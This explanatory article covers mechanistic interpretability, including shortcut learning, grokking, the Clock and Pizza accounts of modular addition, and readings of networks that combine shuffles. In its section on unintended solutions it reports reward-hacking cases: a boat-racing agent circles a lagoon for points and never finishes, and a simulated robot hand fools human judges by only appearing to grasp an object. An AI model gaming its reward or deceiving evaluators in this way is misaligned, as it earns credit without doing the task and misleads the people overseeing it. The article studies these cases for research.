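# Unintended algorithms found by reading what models have learned

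## What it means to read a learned solution

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task without anyone writing out the steps. An engineer picks a model with many adjustable parts, supplies example inputs with the right answers, and runs a program that adjusts the parts until the model's answers match. People usually judge the model by its test score, without looking at the procedure it learned. But some learned models can be read, meaning that a researcher can work out from the model itself which steps it carries out. Sometimes these are the steps researchers expected, and sometimes they are a method nobody intended. A few of the unintended methods were good, while others scored well on tests for the wrong reason.

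### How a model earns its score

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a starting number called the seed. A program measures the loss, which is the gap between the network's answers and the right ones, changes every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A big enough network can shrink the loss to almost nothing by memorising the training examples, so engineers hold some examples back and score the model on those. For this held-out test, they usually split one pool of examples at random, so the test examples are new but are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the training examples.

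A learned rule can match the intended one on many inputs and still fail on others. Suppose a model trained to tell prime numbers from composite ones learns to call a number above 1 prime if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if none of those four divides it. This rule is right for every number below 121, because a composite number always has a prime factor no bigger than its square root, and the first prime missing from the list is 11. The rule first fails at 121, which is 11 times 11, and then at 143, 169, 187 and other numbers, for a total of 63 errors up to 1,000.

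A held-out test can't reveal the rule's fault if all the examples are below 121, however many it contains. Even on numbers up to 1,000, the rule still scores about 94%, which looks like a good model with a little noise, and a test of twenty random numbers would turn up no errors more than a quarter of the time. But anyone who knows some arithmetic and sees the rule written down will ask why it doesn't divide by 11. Reading the rule also shows which repair would work. Adding 11 to the list only moves the first failure to 169, while dividing by every prime up to the number's square root eliminates the failures.

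D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. Because the pipeline selects models only by that score, which of them it returns is arbitrary. They retrained production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed, and then tested particular behaviours. The held-out scores stayed steady, but the behaviour varied from run to run, and two runs that differed only in their seed could learn different bad rules.

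In other cases, the bad rule scores better than the good one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects some of the doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show. A network that ignored the ink would therefore have scored lower on the held-out test, and trying more seeds would not fix this.

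For very small tasks, researchers can calculate how much the training examples leave undetermined. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks to add digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. When the training examples omitted one whole row of the addition table, the best possible predictor, given a declared class of candidate rules, had an expected accuracy of only 71% on the test cells. None of 144 runs, using networks of three sizes up to 50 million weights, significantly beat the ceiling Ootani had calculated for it, so a larger network did not make up for information missing from the examples.

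### Three kinds of unintended solution

The intended solution to a task is the procedure the designers had in mind, or any other procedure that gives the same answers on every input they care about. A learned procedure can differ from the one the designers had in mind in three ways.

A learned solution can be an unfamiliar correct algorithm, which is right on every input but works in a way people did not expect. By Wilson's theorem, for example, a whole number *n* above 1 is prime exactly when it divides 1 plus the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Testing for primes this way is always correct but extremely slow. An engineer who found a network using this test would be surprised but would have nothing to fix. The only concern with an unfamiliar algorithm of this kind is whether it really is right on every input, which takes a proof or a complete check to establish.

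A shortcut is a learned rule that scores well on the training and test inputs but gives wrong answers on other inputs the designers care about. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what people need it for as well as on what the model does. The four-divisor rule is a shortcut if people need it for numbers above 120, but it is a good rule if they only need it for two-digit numbers.

An exploit earns its score through a flaw in the scoring program instead of by doing the task. A prime-tester that copied the answer key from the disk would be an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising solutions, and several are exploits. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded a learning program with the game's own points, some of which come from hitting targets along the course. The program steered into a lagoon and circled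 there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. In another case, human judges watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object.

Exploits and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both earn high scores without doing what the engineer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for systems that pursue goals. In specification gaming, the designers wrote down the wrong objective, while in goal misgeneralization the objective was correct but the system learned something else that happened to do well in training. The boat race therefore needs a better scoring rule. The prime rule's answers were all marked correctly,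 so it needs examples such as 121, on which the shortcut and the intended solution disagree.

Surprise alone does not show which kind one is looking at. Dharna and colleagues also retell the story of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and it helped win the game. The move was brilliant, but it was only one output. Nobody had read the procedure behind it or could tell from the move whether that procedure was sound in other positions.

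### The 2020 account of shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of shortcuts. It sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Only some possible rules fit the training examples, only some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of those keep working on data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are rules that pass the held-out test but fail on the systematically different data.

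Their toy example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify them by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location, and all three rules would give the right answers on a held-out test with the same layout. The network learned location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to chance. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where something appears in the picture. The shortcut therefore depended on the engineer's choice of model as well as the data.

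Geirhos and colleagues gathered cases of the same pattern. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed cows on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Their oldest case is of rats that seemed to tell a maze's walls apart by colour but were smelling the paint. They also borrowed a rule from animal psychology called Morgan's Canon. In their version, nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result.

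The advice is sound but incomplete. It allows for a human-like ability or a shortcut, but not for an unfamiliar algorithm that is correct. Nearly all the evidence is also behavioural, meaning that it comes from a model's outputs on chosen inputs. Someone suspected a shortcut, built a test on which it would fail, and saw the model fail. This method works only when someone suspects the right shortcut and thinks of a test for it, such as moving the star.

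### Ways of reading

Reading a model means describing the procedure it carries out. How far to trust the description depends a good deal on the evidence the researcher had.

A learned solution is easiest to read when it is already text. Some methods search for a solution among computer programs, and others produce lists of rules or decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests. In these cases, a reader sees exactly what runs, but its consequences can still be unclear. The prime rule is one line long, yet a reader has to know about square roots to see where it fails. A tree with thousands of branches is too large to read in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that important decisions call for models that people can interpret from the start, and that explanations fitted afterwards to an opaque model are a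 poor replacement.

One way to explain a model is to fit a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to imitate it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as how accurately such an imitation matches the original model. A tree's fidelity limits what one can learn from it, and even a tree that imitates the model perfectly may reach its answers by different steps.

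Another approach studies the complete pattern of a model's answers without looking inside it. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, did this for small networks that compute the largest number dividing two given numbers, and found that three short rules account for almost every answer, including the wrong ones. Rules like these can predict exactly where a model will fail. The description is complete if the researcher can test every input, but Charton tested samples of 100,000 from about a trillion possible pairs, so arithmetic is needed to extend the rules to the rest. This approach also doesn't reveal the steps inside the network. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, a model's ability to compute a function does not tell us how it computes it.

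To learn that, researchers have to reverse-engineer the weights. Most of the networks they have studied this way are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer first turns each input symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Attention then lets each position in the input collect information from other positions, and the network computes how much weight to give each one. Layers of simple units between rounds of attention transform the numbers at each position separately. Many of these units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that attention and the simple units both add their results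 to a shared running total, and this is a large part of why people can analyze a transformer piece by piece.

The weights are not labelled, and a researcher may find one pathway that produces a behaviour and miss others. Barez and colleagues list this incompleteness among the method's main limits, along with the resources it requires in large models. Tiny networks trained on tiny tasks are easier to examine fully. Ootani notes that with around 10,000 weights and a few hundred possible inputs, a researcher can inspect every unit on every input, and so check a guess about the mechanism against every case.

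A learned solution may have more than one consistent interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a small network trained to compute XOR (the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network had two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 parts of it that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They repeated the search on other small networks, and none had exactly one such interpretation.

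These rival readings weaken any claim to have found *the* algorithm in a network, including some claims about unfamiliar algorithms. They matter less for spotting shortcuts, because the network computes XOR under every reading. XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of readings fell, at least up to four gates. It is unclear whether the number falls far enough on richer tasks. In just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still counted 3,209 valid circuits.

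### Grokking

Much of the work on reading weights began with an odd observation about training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division. In under 1,000 steps it got nearly all of its training examples right, but nearly none of the others. An engineer would normally have stopped there, but the researchers kept training. After about 100,000 steps, accuracy on the unseen half began to climb, and close to a million steps in, it was nearly perfect. They called this late, sudden success grokking. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team first noticed it because a colleague went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

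Networks do not always get beyond memorising. Power and colleagues found one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, that their network only memorised within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

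Grokking is useful for studying how to read networks because one network contains two very different procedures at different times, with practically the same training score. The task is also small and exact, so a proposed reading is easy to check. Large language models are messier. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that they usually see each training example about once, so the original definition of grokking, which involves a long stretch of further training on memorised examples, needs adapting. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) adapted it by building stand-ins for the training and test sets based on what the models had been exposed to. In models with 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy on five points of English grammar rose first on the stand-in training set and only later on the stand-in test set.

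The networks of Power and colleagues received each number as a bare symbol, with no digits or order, so nothing in the input identified the task as arithmetic. With numbers presented this way, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. Yet when the researchers plotted the weights that a network trained on modular addition used for its possible answers, the numbers lay around a circle, in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. The plot showed how the network had arranged the numbers, but not what it did with them.

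## Networks that add on a circle

To add two numbers modulo 59, most people would add them in the ordinary way and subtract 59 if the total was 59 or more. Small neural networks trained on this task instead place the numbers on a circle, like the one Power and colleagues plotted, and add by combining positions on it. Researchers have described two such procedures, the Clock and the Pizza, which use different steps but can both give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether trained networks use the Clock.

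### The Clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. It had four attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism) followed by 512 ReLU units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, and they then worked out from its weights how it added. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the Clock.

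On a clock face, for example, each hour is 30° further round the dial, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

The network stores positions as coordinates and not as angles, so it needs a few more steps. The embedding of *a* contains cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle between one number and the next, here 30°. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

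cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 10 + 3, the coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1. Each identity multiplies coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*. Networks are good at adding and much worse at multiplying, so anyone who says that a network uses the Clock has to identify which part of it multiplies.

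Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* by how closely its position matches that of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1. On the dial, 10 + 3 is 1, so the number 1 gets that score. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle the lead over a neighbour shrinks to about 0.0015. The network gets a bigger lead by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. A circle's frequency, *k*, is the number of places round the circle from each number to the next, so *w* is *k* times 360° divided by the modulus. On a 12-hour dial with frequency 5, successive numbers are 150° apart, which puts 0 and 1 almost opposite each other. The waves for frequencies 1 and 5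 both peak at the right answer and cancel at its two neighbours, so adding their scores gives the right answer 2, the neighbours 0, and the strongest rivals 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues read used five of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights that turn the ReLU units' outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at these frequencies. The network has about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*, and five cosine waves of the predicted form accounted for 95% of their variance.

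A good fit could be a coincidence, so they also tested how changing the network affected its performance. When they replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of *a* and *b*, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry these waves (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the units' outputs made the network do worse than uniform guessing. These results are strong evidence that the network's answers depend on cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), but weaker evidence about how the network computes them.

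Reading the network also changed the explanation of grokking by showing that the sudden success on unseen pairs came at the end of a gradual change. Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could measure throughout training how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular procedure grew steadily while the test loss stayed flat. The network started getting unseen pairs right only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

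Nobody programmed the network to use circles. Tan, Gai and Zhang argue in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that weight decay favours circles because a circle needs only two dimensions, however many numbers are on it.

### The Pizza

Attention is the most obvious way for a transformer to multiply, because the weight it gives each input depends on the inputs themselves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this option by training transformers to add modulo 59 with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Apart from a fixed term for each input's position in the sequence, the networks' ReLU units receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings. The networks learned to add anyway, and their embeddings still formed circles.

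The procedure that Zhong and colleagues found starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) )

The part in the large brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The size of the factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into thin slices, which give the Pizza its name. Unlike the Clock, which works with points on the rim of the circle, the Pizza works with points inside it.

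For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). It lies 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°, which is half the 30° where 1 sits. The network now has to double the angle and make sure that a negative factor does no harm. Absolute values do both jobs. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and the same trick with the axes turned by 45° gives roughly sin 2*t*. ReLU units can produce an absolute value easily, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Scoring then works as in the Clock, and the result is

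|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 10 + 3 the factor is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26 and its neighbours 0.22. The right answer's lead is only about 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the Clock. The procedure fails for 1 + 7 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0.

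Extra circles usually fix this, though not modulo 12. On any circle with an odd frequency, 1 and 7 are again opposite each other and every answer scores 0. A circle with an even frequency puts 8 and 2 at the same point, so the right answer, 8, and the wrong answer, 2, get the same score. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Modulo 13, a single circle of frequency 1 scores the right answer to 1 + 7 at 0.12 and its neighbours at 0.11, a gap too small to be reliable in a network that only approximates the formula. A circle of frequency 2 puts 1 and 7 side by side. Adding its scores raises the right answer to 1.09, while the next-highest answer scores 0.74.

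Zhong and colleagues observed this repair in a network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, the network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at particular distances between *a* and *b*. With the three main circles together, it got 99.7% right.

Adding three more circles that had seemed redundant removed the remaining errors. Each is a companion to a main circle, with twice its frequency, so two numbers that are opposite on the main circle are at the same point on the companion. The network takes the midpoint there too, but it reads the angle off directly, with a minus sign. The companion's score is −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* taken from the main circle, and it helps most where the main circle fails. If the companion gets half the weight of the main circle, the combined factor in front of the last cosine stays between 0.5 and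 0.75. Even 1 + 7 modulo 12 then comes out right. The table gives the score of the right answer, then that of its neighbours, using one main circle of frequency 1.

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock | Pizza | Pizza with companion at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.97 and 0.84 | 0.53 and 0.46 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 and 0.87 | 0.26 and 0.22 | 0.69 and 0.60 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 and 0.87 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.43 |

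The formula with two absolute values is only a sketch of what the ReLU units do, and it can be off by as much as 0.17. Real networks use dozens of units for each circle and do better. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how. Each unit has a phase, which sets the direction on the circle where it responds most strongly, and its effect on the scores has twice that phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles, one for each unit, and calculus gives the exact area:

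∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] · cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *φ* runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the Clock's score again, so the layer doubles the angle without multiplying *a* by *b*.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles approximated the true area with an error of only 3% to 5%. They used the integral to prove a limit on the error without trying every input. They also trained 151 networks from different seeds. In 100 of these, every unit had the same main frequency going in and coming out, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles in those networks. Their training set-up therefore usually produces networks that fit this account, though some fit it loosely or not at all.

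In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubling of phases in simpler networks without attention. They describe the layer as a majority vote. A single unit gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when the phases of many units are evenly spaced.

### Telling the two apart

Checking answers could not have revealed that there were two procedures. Zhong and colleagues kept only the training runs that ended with no errors on held-out pairs, and modulo 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, few enough to test every one. A network that uses the Clock and a network that uses the Pizza can both answer every pair correctly. Both procedures are unfamiliar correct algorithms, in the terms used earlier, and the evidence about them has to come from the sizes of the scores or from inside the network.

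Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention to one with trained attention. Their first measure, gradient symmetry, compares the effect on a score of slightly changing the embedding of *a* with the effect of making the same change to the embedding of *b*. A Pizza network works from the sum of the two embeddings, so the two effects should be equal. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's embedding generally depends on the other number, and the two effects differ. Gradient symmetry was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the one with trained attention.

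The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the score of the right answer. It is the average spread of that score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

They also isolated one circle at a time in the first network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%.

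The evidence that the first network used the Pizza is therefore good. The evidence that the second used the Clock is weaker, because much of it only shows that the network was not a pure Pizza. The Clock formula predicts that the right answer always gets the same score, but with a single circle left in the second network, that score varied with *a* + *b*. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the last step worked imperfectly once they had removed the other circles.

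Zhong and colleagues then looked at what determines which of the two procedures a network learns. They mixed fixed and trained attention in varying proportions and called the share of trained attention the attention rate. Nearly all the networks with circular embeddings looked like Pizzas at low rates and like Clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between. Wider networks needed a higher rate before they looked like Clocks, which the researchers attribute to extra width making the linear layers more capable but doing little for attention. After several tries at eight times the usual width, they found a network with fully trained attention that met their definition of a Pizza, so trained attention does not guarantee the Clock-like pattern.

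Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks did not fit this comparison. Among the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, 34.31% had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% for two layers, 11.55% for three and 6.08% for four. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study.

These figures may understate how many networks used circles, because a network counted as circular only if its embeddings were almost pure waves in each of the four directions in which they varied most. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces looping curves of this kind, so some of the other networks may also have been using circles that the measure failed to separate. Even so, the neat account of two procedures came from a minority of the networks that solved the task.

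### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one scheme based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Neither remainder alone is enough to identify it.

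Circles can work in a similar way. Modulo 66, a circle of frequency 11 has six positions, and numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6 share a position. A unit tuned to one position therefore responds to exactly the numbers with one of those remainders. Modulo 67, which is prime, no two numbers share a position, but a unit still responds to the numbers that land near the point it is tuned to. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each circle narrows the answer to one of these groups, and only the right answer is in the selected group on every circle.

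The scheme explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead over every rival grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five frequencies chosen at random modulo 59 give a lead of more than 0.5 with a probability of at least 90%. When they trained networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly this way. Modulo 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that give exact remainder classes, as one would expect if the comparison with the theorem is more than a metaphor.

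To test the scheme, the researchers fitted simple waves to the units of networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, nearly every unit's input was a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and replacing units with their fitted waves mostly left accuracy intact. They suggest that the same idea covers networks that learn to combine permutations.

The scheme is very general, though. It requires several frequencies and units that pick out neighbourhoods on each circle, which both the Clock and the Pizza have. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry it out, just as one search method can run on different data structures. So their result is compatible with the two procedures of Zhong and colleagues and describes what those procedures have in common.

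A second paper from several of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), goes further. It argues that the Clock does not arise in practice, and that networks with trained attention use the Pizza's disc too. The two accounts predict different inputs to the ReLU units. If attention does the Clock's multiplication, all pairs with the same sum should arrive at one point on the rim of a circle, whereas if attention only adds, those pairs should be spread along a line through a disc.

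Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the units that share a frequency, and plotted each group's combined inputs for every pair of numbers. A network labelled a Clock showed the same disc as the Pizza. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks of their own and recorded the pair to which each unit responded most strongly. Whether attention was fixed or trained, these pairs mostly had *a* close to *b*, as expected if units respond to the midpoint. Finally, they used topology to tell discs from circles by counting holes, and found that the first layer mostly gave discs under both kinds of attention.

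Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two embeddings into the ReLU units side by side instead of adding them, so each unit could have one phase for *a* and an unrelated phase for *b*. The inputs then formed a different shape, a torus, which is the surface of a ring doughnut. Such a network avoids the Pizza's weakness because a pair of inputs that leaves one unit inactive still activates others with different phases.

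This also casts doubt on distance irrelevance as a sign of the Clock. Networks of this third kind score high on the measure even though they have no attention to do the multiplying. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the measure to such networks, which add modulo 31 with separate weights for the two numbers, and reports values from 0.976 to 0.990 for every seed, compared with 0.85 for Zhong and colleagues' own Clock.

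The final scores are no better a guide. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete scores of a network with fixed attention, which should be the clearest case of a Pizza. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. This wave contributes a score of the same form as the companion circles do, which makes the Pizza's factor nearly constant, as the last column of the table shows, so the result looks much like a Clock. The Pizza formula had fitted better for Zhong and colleagues because they looked at one circle at a time, which removes the companion.

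For the same reason, the new result weakens Nanda and colleagues' work less than it might seem to. Their best evidence came from the ReLU outputs and the final scores, where cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) appears under both accounts. They wrote that attention and the ReLU layer together computed the trigonometric identities. The new result casts doubt instead on Zhong and colleagues' claim that multiplication by attention is the distinguishing feature of the Clock.

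Still, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues overstate their case when they say that both designs implement the same algorithm. They recalculated gradient symmetry for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*, where Zhong and colleagues had used a random sample of 100. Individual networks overlapped, but the averages for the two kinds of attention still differed by a margin that the researchers label very strong in their own table. They also report that under trained attention a few units in the first layer receive a wave in *a* + *b*, the product term that the Clock requires, and they describe attention there as a weak extra source of multiplication. That suggests a Pizza with a little of the Clock mixed in, and Zhong and colleagues had allowed for hybrids.

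It is also unclear how widely the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply. They trained their own networks with much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues had used, and they plotted only one of each kind from the released networks. However, McCracken and colleagues had varied the weight decay widely and still found that simple sums of waves fitted the first layer best. The pure Clock is probably rare or absent in networks like these, though trained attention probably still changes the procedure somewhat.

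Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A later paper, *Assign and Add* (2026), is indirectly relevant. It studies a transformer trained on a harder arithmetic task and shows a unit whose inputs almost perfectly match the pattern that theory predicts for networks without attention. This fits the sceptics' view, but the evidence comes from only one unit.

Recent papers still use the old names. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), from October, describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as using the Clock. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, lists the Clock and the Pizza as two solutions to the same task and cites McCracken and colleagues as having unified them. A direct next step would be to repeat the disc test on many more of the networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as Clocks, especially those with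 the lowest gradient symmetry, where a real Clock is most likely to turn up.

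## How a reading is checked, and how some were overturned

Later researchers have challenged other readings besides the Clock. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, trained to combine shuffles, and each gave a different account of how it works. The last team also used its account to prove how accurate each network is. The proof worked for only about half of the networks, and the team had not fully understood how the others also got the right answers.

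### Shuffles, cosets and matrices

Three cards in a row can be shuffled in six ways, counting the shuffle that moves nothing. Doing one shuffle after another always amounts to one of the six, and every shuffle has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group. The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the first card to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

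Two of the six shuffles leave the card in place 3 where it is. They form a smaller group, called a subgroup, because combining them never moves that card. Sorting all six shuffles by where they send the card in place 3 gives three piles of two, and each pile is a coset of the subgroup. Sorting by which card ends up in place 3 gives different piles, which are also cosets. In general, a coset is the set of shuffles you get by combining every member of a subgroup with the same shuffle, always before it or always after it.

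A representation replaces each shuffle with a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For three cards, the three places can be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle then rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it unchanged, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The group of shuffles of five cards, called S5, has a similar representation with 4 × 4 matrices, in which the places are five points equally far apart in four-dimensional space. S5 also has a much cruder representation, the sign, which replaces a shuffle with 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

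### Two readings of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine any two of the 120 shuffles in S5. Each network received the two shuffles as bare symbols, passed their embeddings through one layer of ReLU units and scored all 120 answers. The researchers concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices in the ReLU layer, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer.

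The comparison uses the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the shuffle that moves nothing, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation. To score a candidate, the network would multiply the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and take the trace of the result. If the candidate is right, the two matrices cancel and the trace is as large as it can be. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is twice the Clock's score.

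Several results seemed to support this reading. Traces from two representations, the sign and a 4 × 4 one, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation cut the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which matches one for the sign plus 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Chughtai and colleagues also reported that they could extract the multiplied matrices from the units' outputs.

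In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. For most ReLU units, each of the two inputs contributed only a few distinct values to the number going into the unit, and shuffles in the same coset of some subgroup contributed the same value. S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to try all of them on every unit.

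In their example, two ReLU units together detect whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The earlier shuffle sends that card to some place, and the later shuffle takes the card from some place and puts it in place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if these two places are the same. The network gives the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one place's number from the other's, so a result of 0 means a match. The first unit also outputs 0 when the difference is negative, but the second unit, which has the signs reversed, is active for those differences. Both units are therefore inactive only when the card makes the move. There are 25 possible moves of one card, and knowing which of them happened identifies the shuffle.

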